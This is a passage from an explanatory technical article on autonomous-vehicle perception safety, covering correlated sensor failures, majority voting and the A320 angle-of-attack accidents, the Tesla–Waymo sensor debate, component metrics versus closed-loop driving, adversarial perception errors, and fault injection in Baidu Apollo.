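where E is the average over conditions. The second step is just the definition of variance. (E[θ])² is the figure that an engineer gets by multiplying the two average failure rates, and Var(θ) is the amount by which that figure is too low. Since a variance cannot be negative, two channels of this kind never do better than independence, and they only match it if every condition is equally hard.

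Suppose each channel misses 10 per cent of hazards in fog, fog makes up 0.1 per cent of all cases, and misses in other conditions are negligible. Each channel's average miss rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, as before. But both miss in 0.1² × 0.001 of cases, or 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the rate if their misses were independent. If the camera has just missed a hazard, the car is almost certainly in fog, so the probability that the LiDAR has missed it too is about 10 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent.

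In each row of the table below, both channels have a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 when tested separately. The rows differ only in how concentrated the misses are.

| Share of cases that are hard | Miss rate of each channel in hard cases | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the second channel adds nothing. An engineer cannot tell which row applies from testing each channel separately, and the rows differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

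Distance and object size also contribute to this variance, even on a clear day. A car twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels and returns about a quarter as many laser points, so distant and small objects are hard for both cameras and LiDAR.

### Evidence from programs and neural networks

The best-known test of independence also comes from software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

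Supporters of N-version programming attacked these results, which first appeared in 1985 and then in a longer paper in 1986. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the work and pointed out that it had examined only one aspect of the technique, the independence of failures. The experiment therefore does not show that redundancy is useless. In the fog example, the second channel still reduces misses by a factor of ten, a large improvement but much smaller than the expected factor of 10,000.

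Neural networks also seem to make correlated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found this in networks tested on simple classification problems. Committees of up to five networks, retrained with a loss function designed to make them more independent, still fell far short of the performance predicted for independent subsystems. Recognising simple images is very different from driving, so the size of the correlation probably does not carry over, but the result does show that engineers cannot get independence just by training for it.

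There is much less evidence on camera and LiDAR channels in real traffic. The corruption benchmarks report average scores, not how often two channels miss the same object at the same moment. Cao and colleagues, however, recorded which sensors detected each object. They found that the sensors often miss different objects, but that this depends strongly on the type of object. The share that only the camera detected was much larger for traffic cones than for trucks. A single value of c for "camera and LiDAR" would average over such differences.

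Measuring c directly is also difficult. Suppose each of Mobileye's subsystems fails once in 100,000 cases. If c is 1, a given pair fails together once in 10 billion cases, and the system meets its target. If c is 1,000, as in the fog example, the pair fails together once in 10 million cases, and the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 600 times the target. A test with 100,000 examples would almost certainly contain no joint failure in either situation, so it cannot show whether c is low enough to justify the saving in test data.

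Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion about redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

This conclusion is less discouraging when engineers know which conditions are hard. In the fog example, 1,000 recorded hazards in fog would be enough to expose the problem, because each channel would miss about 100 of them and about 10 would be missed by both. Sampling hard conditions on purpose takes far less effort than waiting for them to occur, but it cannot find a hard condition that nobody has thought of.

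### Different sensors can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model gives both channels the same θ, which suits two cameras better than a camera and a radar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions built by different methods. With a separate function for each channel, the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

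The covariance is positive if the same conditions are hard for both channels, zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if one tends to do well in conditions where the other does badly. A negative covariance makes the pair more reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts.

Suppose the camera misses 10 per cent of hazards in fog and none elsewhere, as before, and the second channel is a radar that also misses 1 in 10,000 overall. If the radar's misses are spread evenly over all conditions, both channels miss the same hazard once in 100 million cases. If the radar misses hazards only next to metal barriers in clear weather, the two never miss together. Channels that fail in different conditions can therefore be safer than channels that fail independently, and designers should look for them.

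*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case in this extended model. The reason is a standard inequality:

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ √(E[θ_A²] × E[θ_B²])

If two cameras would miss together once in 100,000 cases, and two LiDARs equally often, then a camera and a LiDAR cannot miss together more often than that. This is a good argument for mixing sensors that are about equally reliable, but it is weaker if one kind is much better. If two LiDARs would miss together only once in 10 million cases, the limit for the mixed pair is once in a million, so the mixed pair could miss together more often than two LiDARs.

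In its paper, Mobileye argues from physics that c should be small. Radar works well in bad weather but may respond to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both camera and LiDAR, but Mobileye expects the camera to miss objects and the LiDAR to detect ghosts, because laser pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since Mobileye counts misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not coincide.

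The argument about radar is convincing, and stronger than any available for two programs written from one specification. The argument about LiDAR is only half right. Fog also removes the weak returns from distant objects, and a camera is likely to lose those objects too. So the covariance between camera and LiDAR is probably positive for distant hazards.

### Causes that no choice of sensor removes

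Some failures come from something the channels share. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or condition makes several channels fail together. If a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause and the rest are independent, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1 per cent, both channels fail together about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of this rate comes from the first term, so making the independent failures rarer would hardly help.

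According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors degrade independently can be wrong for three categories of fault, including software and calibration faults. Software faults, such as frozen frames or delays, corrupt the data before it reaches the fusion module. Calibration faults shift all the data from a sensor while the sensor still appears healthy, and the paper notes that reweighting the features cannot correct the shift. Physical conditions such as strong light or rain can also affect several sensors at once.

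Counting sensors is therefore a poor way to measure redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends counting the capabilities and failure conditions that a set of sensors covers, since cameras, LiDAR and radar each provide only part of the information the car needs. A car may have three ways to detect a lorry but only one way to see that a traffic light is red, because neither LiDAR nor radar measures the colour of a lamp. Coverage can also vary by direction, so a car that has lost its left-hand camera may have enough sensors in total but too few on its left.

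### What the combination rule does

So far, a miss by both channels has counted as a miss by the system. That is correct only if the system accepts a hazard that either channel reports. Other rules give different results. The table shows these for channels that each miss 1 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations, assuming their errors are independent.

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms |
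|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Accept a report from either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Require both of two to agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Require at least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Combining two channels reduces either misses or false alarms but almost doubles the other. False alarms can be dangerous because, as Mobileye points out, a car that brakes hard at high speed for no reason may endanger the car behind. At ten decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.99 per cent would mean a false alarm about every five seconds, so no designer could use the "either" rule with channels this poor.

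A third channel reduces both kinds of error, which is why majority voting is appealing. But it is no better protected against conditions that are hard for every channel. In the fog example, a majority of three similar channels misses 2.8 per cent of hazards in fog, or about 1 in 36,000 cases overall. If the channels failed independently across all cases, the overall rate would be about 1 in 33 million.

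Learned fusion modules have no explicit rule, but some in effect require the sensors to agree. CLOCs does this by giving low scores to unmatched LiDAR boxes, and some camera-radar detectors do it by discarding unmatched radar points. Under such a rule, adding a radar to catch the camera's misses brings little benefit.

### Two frozen sensors and a correct one

Aircraft have long used majority voting, and one accident shows how it can fail. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea off the south of France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before returning it to its owner at the end of a lease, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

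The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If the angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers normally intervene first. Albright (2016), quoting the investigators' findings, reports that workers had rinsed the fuselage with water three days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during cruise, and the vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two readings were close to each other and normal for cruising flight.

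The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that the stall protection worked. It never activated, because the two frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The third sensor was working and triggered the stall warning at about the right angle.

A later German investigation explains the voting rule. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) concerns an Airbus A321, a longer version of the same aircraft. Its computers compare each reading with the mean of all three and reject a unit whose reading is too far away. As long as units 1 and 2 remain, the computers use only those two for further calculations. Suppose two sensors have frozen at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees and the real angle rises to 16. The mean is then

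(4.2 + 3.8 + 16) / 3 = 8

The frozen readings are 3.8 and 4.2 degrees from the mean, and the correct one is 8 degrees away. Whenever two faulty sensors agree, the correct sensor is about twice as far from the mean as each of them, so the rule rejects it first.

The crash had other causes besides voting. The crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual specified 14,000. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the automatic trim had also moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and the pilots did not correct this by hand when the automation disengaged. At a safe altitude, they might have survived the same sensor fault.

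In November 2014, two sensors froze on the A321 investigated by BFU as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The protection activates at a smaller angle as an aircraft flies faster, and this threshold fell to 4.2 degrees while the frozen sensors were reporting about 4.5. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed its nose down, and it descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. They also rejected the third sensor, which was correct. The crew regained control and later, on the advice of technicians on the ground, disabled the protection by switching off one of the two units receiving the frozen readings. The same fault under the same kind of rule can therefore cause a miss on one flight and a false alarm on another.

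After the flight, the manufacturer examined all three sensors with BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. All three had worked normally at take-off. Airbus told airlines that if this happened again, crews should switch off two of the three units, which would stop the vote but give up the redundancy.

Voting protects only against a minority of faulty sensors. Two sensors of the same design in the same freezing air can fail together, so their votes are not independent. The same would be true of six cameras in the same low sun.

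### Do disagreeing sensors make a car less safe?

Tesla has removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras. After Uber's chief executive called the combination of camera, radar and LiDAR the right solution, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied in August 2025 that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", as Teslarati reports. Musk asked "which one wins?" if the sensors disagree.

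This is a serious question, because two sensors that disagree have no majority, and a weighted average of two distances mixes the wrong reading with the right one. Some benchmark results fit Musk's claim. BEVFusion with half of its LiDAR view missing scored lower than a camera-only version, and a few degrees of misalignment made three fusion models score lower than their own LiDAR-only versions.

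But these results concern particular fusion modules with a faulty input, and the same modules usually did better with two working sensors than with one. Removing the LiDAR also leaves the camera's errors in place while removing the disagreement that would have revealed them. When a camera-only car misses a pedestrian in the dark, it has no conflicting LiDAR reading to show that anything is wrong. Littlewood and Miller's result also counts against relying on one kind of sensor, since most conditions that are hard for one camera are hard for the others too.

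Musk supported the claim by saying that Waymo's cars cannot drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, at that time with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) now lists "an expanding network of freeways" among the places where its cars drive themselves. Musk also wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, but he gave no figures in the post. According to Electrek (2025), which is critical of Musk's approach, Tesla's own engineers had reportedly argued for keeping the radar.

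Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, answered the general argument in August 2026 without naming Tesla. As quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he agrees that humans drive with eyes alone, that extra sensors add complexity, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for an assistance product or for roughly human-level driving. But for safety far beyond human level, he says, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Eckhardt and Lee's formula would predict such a curve. Better software can reduce the errors that cameras make in ordinary conditions, but the remaining failures are concentrated in the dark or in glare, where all the cameras are weak.

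TechRadar recounts Dolgov's example of a branch that got caught in a Waymo car's wipers and blocked a camera lens. The car used its other sensors to return to its depot. The example shows the value of a second kind of sensor, but it does not answer Musk's question, because a blocked lens is easy to recognise. Deciding which sensor to believe is much harder when both deliver plausible data.

The companies' road records favour Waymo, but they don't isolate the effect of the sensors. Carscoops (2026) reports that Waymo has driven 220 million miles without a human driver and Tesla 380,000. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an Electrek analysis in which Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car. We can learn almost nothing about rare, severe crashes from so few driverless Tesla miles, and the companies also differ in their software, maps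 and operating areas. Waymo's record does show that a car with three kinds of sensor can drive on a very large scale, so engineers can manage contention between sensors.

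## Does a better score for one part mean a safer whole?

An engineer who finds a weak channel will usually try to improve it. In large machine-learning systems, this is easy to do one model at a time, because different teams often train the models separately and replace them on different schedules. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that replacing one model with a better one can make such a system worse, even after engineers retrain every model that depends on the new one. They call this a self-defeating improvement.

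Worse results would be unsurprising without retraining, because a detector that has learned to work with one depth model's output will probably do worse when the patterns in that output change. A self-defeating improvement is more serious because the detector does worse even after retraining on the new output.

### Where the extra error comes from

Suppose an upstream model v passes its output to a downstream model w, and R is the expected error of the final result. Wu and colleagues split the gap between the actual system and the best possible one, w\*, into three parts:

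R(w ∘ v) − R(w\*) = [R(w† ∘ v) − R(w\*)] + [R(w‡ ∘ v) − R(w† ∘ v)] + [R(w ∘ v) − R(w‡ ∘ v)]

Here w† is the best conceivable use of v's output, and w‡ is the best use that the chosen type of downstream model can represent. The three brackets are:

- Upstream error, the loss that remains however well the downstream model uses v's output. It can grow when v's own score rewards something the final task doesn't need. A model that separates cats from dogs may score better if it gives all dogs nearly the same features, but a downstream model can then no longer tell the breeds apart.
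- Downstream approximation error, the loss from using too simple a downstream model. More accurate output from v may arrange two classes so that only a curve separates them, which is no help to a model that can only draw straight lines.
- Downstream estimation error, the loss from limited training data and imperfect training. The new output may call for a more complicated boundary than the available examples can pin down.

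If an update changed these errors from 10, 3 and 2 percentage points to 8, 7 and 2, the upstream model would become more useful for the task, but the system's total error would rise from 15 points to 17.

A system with two upstream models also has a compatibility error, because the best version of one model depends on the other. Suppose there are ten hazards. The LiDAR channel misses hazards 1 and 2, the camera channel misses hazards 3, 4 and 5, and the system accepts a report from either channel, so it catches all ten. A new camera model misses only hazards 1 and 2. The camera's detection rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent, but the system's falls from 100 to 80 per cent. Retraining the fusion module cannot help, because neither channel now carries any sign of those two hazards. A similar loss can occur when two models make opposite errors that cancel out and an engineer corrects only one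 of the errors.

Such dependence between models is called entanglement. Because of it, engineers cannot replace a machine-learning model as freely as an ordinary software module, which they can swap for any other that meets the same specification. A learned model has no complete specification, and the models after it adapt to whatever it produces.

### A better depth model and worse detectors

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians with a stereo camera. A first model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right images. The system converts disparity d into depth with the formula

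depth = C / d

where C is a constant of the camera pair. It then turns the depths into an artificial LiDAR point cloud, in which other models look for objects.

They compared two versions of the disparity model. The old version was trained to minimise depth error, and the new one was trained to minimise disparity error. The test measured disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The detection scores below are AP for 3D boxes on KITTI, and the pedestrian scores count only people within 20 metres.

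| | Old model | New model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection got worse with both detectors, even though disparity had become slightly more accurate. The drops are only about one point, so chance may account for part of them, but the scores for boxes seen from above fell by about as much. The last column shows that perfect disparity would add more than 20 points for cars, so better depth can help these detectors a great deal.

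The cause is a mismatch between the two scores. Suppose C is 400, which is close to the value for KITTI's cameras. A car at 10 metres then has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an error of one pixel shifts its estimated position by about 25 centimetres. A car at 40 metres has a disparity of 10 pixels, and the same error shifts its estimated position by about 4 metres. The new model's disparity error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but higher beyond that (1.20 against about 1.1). As a result, its depth error fell by roughly 3 centimetres at 10 metres but rose by about a third of a metre at 40. Most of the measured pixels are close to the camera, so the average disparity error fell, but most of the cars are far away, where the upstream error increased.

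The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test covers only the range in which the new model is better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier points from distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn to recognise pedestrians. When they removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, both detectors scored higher with the new disparity model than with the old one. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the new model and 30.53 with the old, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 and 44.10. The new model's output had already contained useful information that the detectors failed to use when distant pedestrians were included in training.

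The remedy helped less than the reversal suggests. For Point-RCNN, the new disparity model with the reduced training data scored 34.20, about the same as the old model with the full data (34.42). The retrained detector's training data also contained no distant pedestrians, so it may be worse at detecting them.

### Correcting one part at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a way to estimate which part of a system is worth improving before anyone builds a better version of that part. They studied a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks the best one. Paid workers corrected the output of one part by hand, the researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, and other workers judged the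 final captions.

| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker, but the reranker offered the larger gain. Some corrections also made captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1 per cent. In an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer, but that word had prevented a worse error. Without it, the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead.

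A captioning system is very different from a car, but its detector feeds its language model just as a perception system feeds a planner. The experiment would also be easy to repeat in driving, since a simulator can supply perfect output for any part. However, it measures only the benefit of a perfect part, and the stereo experiment shows that a partial improvement may make the whole system worse.

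### A missed parked car and a missed pedestrian

Even if every change improved the final list of objects, the car might not become safer, because average precision does not measure danger. Suppose a test set contains 40 cars and 40 pedestrians. One detector finds everything except a car parked in a side street. Another finds everything except a pedestrian who is stepping into the road ahead. Neither raises a false alarm. In both cases, one class has perfect precision up to a recall of 39/40 and therefore an AP of 0.975, the other class has an AP of 1, and the mean is

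(1 + 0.975) / 2 ≈ 0.99

The two detectors get identical scores. If the test set had fewer pedestrians than cars, missing a pedestrian would lower the score more than missing a car, but missing a pedestrian walking away on the far pavement would lower it just as much as missing the one in the road.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, given a map and the objects around it. They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and add up the differences between the two predictions:

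PKL(A) = Σ_Δ D( p(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

A is the detector, s the sensor data, o\* the true objects, and x_{t+Δ} the car's position a time Δ from now. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero if the two are the same, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

To simplify, suppose the car can only stop or drive on. With the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. Without the parked car, this changes to 0.89, and the divergence is about 0.0005. Without the pedestrian, it falls to 0.05, and the divergence is

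0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.4

Missing the pedestrian therefore counts several thousand times as much as missing the parked car, although nobody has told the metric that pedestrians matter.

Philion and colleagues showed online workers 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score (NDS) ranked two sets of detection errors differently, and asked which set was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79 per cent of 730 responses. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that some workers may not have understood the task, and the study measured opinions about danger rather than collisions. Guo, Caesar and colleagues later applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP (*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, 2020).

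PKL also has weaknesses. It measures how much the plan changes, so it rises even when an error only makes the car needlessly cautious. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that PKL may vary drastically with the choice of planner and that its values are hard to interpret. Other metrics do not use a planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weighs a missed object by the peak braking it would require. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 1.25 m/s² to stop within 40 metres, and at 5 m/s² to stop within 10, so missing an object at 10 metres would count for much more.

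### Do detection scores predict driving?

AP is a fairly good guide to driving performance in closed-loop tests, despite these reasons to expect otherwise. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 LiDAR detectors into the same driving system and ran each on 36 routes in the simulator CARLA. They calculated how strongly each detection score correlated with the driving results. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table omits the signs of the correlations.

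| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AP adjusted for orientation | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two scores that compare planned paths predicted collisions less well than plain AP did. This is evidence against planner-centred metrics in general, but Schreier and colleagues measured distances between paths and did not test PKL. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.96, so a simple adjustment for danger worked better than using a planner.

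The correlations are probably higher than an engineer should expect. Half of the 16 detectors were versions from midway through training, and it is easier to predict that a half-trained detector will lead to bad driving than to choose between two good ones. The detection scores also came from the same drives whose outcomes they were supposed to predict, whereas a benchmark score comes from a different dataset. All the tests used one planner, which received correct lane and traffic-light information from the simulator. With only 16 detectors, the order of the scores in the table is much less certain than the finding that every score correlates with driving performance.

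*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports lower correlations with the collision rate in another closed-loop simulation, 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for NDS. The paper's own score, which gives credit for boxes that cover the object as seen from the car and do not place it too far away, reached 0.93. If one detector puts a truck a metre too close and another puts it a metre too far away, both have the same position error and overlap with the true box, but only the second error leaves the planner less room than it expects.

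The difference between the scores is large enough to change decisions. Liao and colleagues examined a system that adds roadside sensors to those of the car. With LiDAR only, the extra sensors raised mAP, measured from the car's viewpoint, from 57.0 to 67.5. On a version of the metric that penalises boxes placed too far away, and so is closer to measuring safety, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system had fewer false alarms but tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. With cameras and LiDAR together, the gain on the distance-sensitive metric was 7.5 points.

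They also used the idea in training. SparseDrive is a driving model that learns perception and planning jointly. They gave more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, in proportion to

(distance of the object's centre / distance of the point)⁴

For an object centred 10 metres away, a point at 8 metres gets a weight of 2.4 and a point at 12 metres a weight of 0.5. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 52.43 to 51.46, while the collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. These figures are averages over ten training runs, so the changes are unlikely to be due to one lucky run. However, the collision rate was calculated by comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, not in a closed-loop test.

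The harm from a perception error also depends on where it occurs. In the probabilistic model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the same probability of a perception failure leads to more harm on open road than at intersections when the car is driving fast, and to more harm at intersections when it is driving slowly. A detector with the same score would therefore give different levels of safety on different routes.

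### A planner can also improve only on paper

Most component scores for planners come from open-loop tests, in which the planner reacts to recorded data and its choices do not affect what it sees next. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that these scores correlated only weakly with how well the models drove in simulation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had.

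Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. Across eight driving models, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) detected no reliable relationship between closed-loop results and the distance between planned and human paths. A score that combines safety, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results, although it put some models in the wrong order. Its collision component alone reached only 0.45, because nearly all the models did almost perfectly on it. In tests of 20 training checkpoints for each of two versions of one model, *iPad* (2025) found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. A likely reason is that recorded traffic cannot react to the car.

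Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) traced one such reversal to its cause in *Beyond the Benchmark*. They adapted a published planner to a new vehicle, first by imitating human drivers and then by training it directly on an open-loop score. The score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but the closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent, and collisions rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent of test events.

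The score covered each planned path as a whole, but the car drove only the first half-second of each plan before the planner made a new one. The adapted planner began each plan about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car's current speed, compared with 0.18 for the original. An uncorrected excess of 0.7 would add almost 5 metres per second over four seconds and seven new plans. The score was almost unaffected by extra speed at the start of a plan, changing by less than 0.001 on average when the researchers made the first segment of human paths one metre per second faster.

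There were only 90 test events, and the researchers had chosen half of them because the original planner failed there in open loop. Success fell by about four events, and collisions rose from four events to eleven. On a public benchmark, the same kind of training improved both scores, so reversals like this can happen but are not the rule. When Zhu and colleagues changed the training to include the consequences of the planner's own speed, the success rate rose to 95.2 per cent, with a lower open-loop score of 0.785.

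### High scores that end in a crash, and attacks that change nothing

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that standard metrics would rate as minor but that would still make a car crash. They tested two planners in five simulated situations, such as overtaking and turning left across traffic. They first made the system reasonably robust by tuning it until, in each situation, it had no collisions in 100 random samples of errors typical of the fusion detector BEVFusion.

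A computer search then found sequences of errors that caused failures in all five situations. Most of these sequences had a higher NDS than 99 per cent of the real scenes on which the researchers had tested BEVFusion. In the left turn, the car collided although perception missed the other vehicles in only one of 390 detections and placed them within 6 centimetres of their true positions on average. The NDS was 0.98. The errors occurred mostly when the cars were close together, and those moments have little effect on an average over the whole scene. The car was safer when it was only following another car. The search then had to remove almost a third of the detections to cause a collision, and the NDS fell to 0.81.

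We cannot tell from the study how often such sequences occur on the road. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the failure, but many of the sequences were fairly likely under the error model. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the total probability of such sequences. Ordinary sampling would also need many samples to settle the matter, because a system with no collisions in 100 samples could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

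Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced published attacks that alter stop signs so that image detectors miss them. They measured detection rates on video of printed signs and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign in 71 per cent of cases, averaged over distance. Yet none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour when it handled an unaltered sign correctly.

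The score is part of the explanation. Averaged in the same way, the detector's miss rate for unaltered signs was already 66 per cent, because it never recognised one more than 20 metres away, so the attack added only about five percentage points to reach the 71 per cent figure.

The rest of the explanation is that cars do not act on single images. A tracker remembers an object and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. If that number is six, and the detector finds the sign in 90 per cent of frames, the chance of missing any particular six in a row is

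0.1⁶ = one in a million

if the misses are independent. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher, but the tracker still removes most isolated errors. In the tests, the system had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

Such attacks can still be dangerous. With a less persistent tracker and gentler braking, one of the same attacks caused violations in half of the runs. A published attack on pedestrian detection led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs on average. When Wang and colleagues designed attacks with the whole vehicle in mind, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The result for the original attacks therefore describes one combination of detector, tracker, speed and brakes.

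The two studies are compatible, because both outcomes depended on when the errors occurred. Sadeghi and colleagues chose errors by their effect on the car, so a few small ones were enough. The published stop-sign attacks had been judged by the number of missed detections, whether or not the car still needed those detections. Component tests can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, and demanding a higher score does not correct this. A stricter threshold would reject many detectors whose errors are harmless, and it could still accept one that misplaces a car for half a second in the middle of a left turn.

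## What happens when sensor faults reach a complete driving system?

If a simulated car crashes while its camera is faulty, the fault may not have caused the crash, because the same software might crash in the same traffic with a perfect camera. To check for this, testers use differential fault injection, which means running each scenario with and without the fault. They count a safety violation in the faulty run only if the clean run has none.

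Suppose the car crashes in 10 of 100 scenarios without a fault and in 30 of the same scenarios with one, and 8 scenarios are in both groups. The method attributes 22 crashes to the fault. It ignores the 2 crashes that the fault prevented, so it measures the harm a fault can do rather than its net effect.

Chance can still produce a false result because simulation timing can vary slightly between runs. Tian and colleagues, who used this method on Baidu's Apollo driving software, tried many settings of each fault in each scenario. They counted a fault as the cause only if more than five of its settings led to a violation. If crashes occurred by chance in 2 per cent of runs and the researchers tried 40 settings, a harmless fault would meet this condition only about once in 7,000 scenarios.

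### Camera and LiDAR faults in Baidu Apollo

Apollo processes camera and LiDAR data with separate models and then fuses the results. FADE, the method of Tian and colleagues, contains models of 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. To simulate rain on a lens, for example, it draws streaks of random length and angle across the image. Where a streak covers a pixel of brightness I, the new brightness is

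t · I + (1 − t) · N

where t is the streak's transparency and N is random noise that stands for refracted light.

A violation can be a collision, getting in another road user's way, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach a destination that the fault-free car reached. A genetic algorithm looks for harmful settings of each fault. It keeps the settings that most reduce the time to a possible collision or push the car furthest from its fault-free path, then combines and varies them.

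The researchers used 100 scenarios per fault and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives average violation counts for half the camera faults and all the LiDAR faults. These counts appear to be numbers of scenarios out of 100.

| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | LiDAR turned on its mount | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the processor | 33.3 | LiDAR shifted on its mount | 90.6 |
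| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Crosstalk from other LiDARs | 78.6 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Camera turned on its mount | 0.6 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

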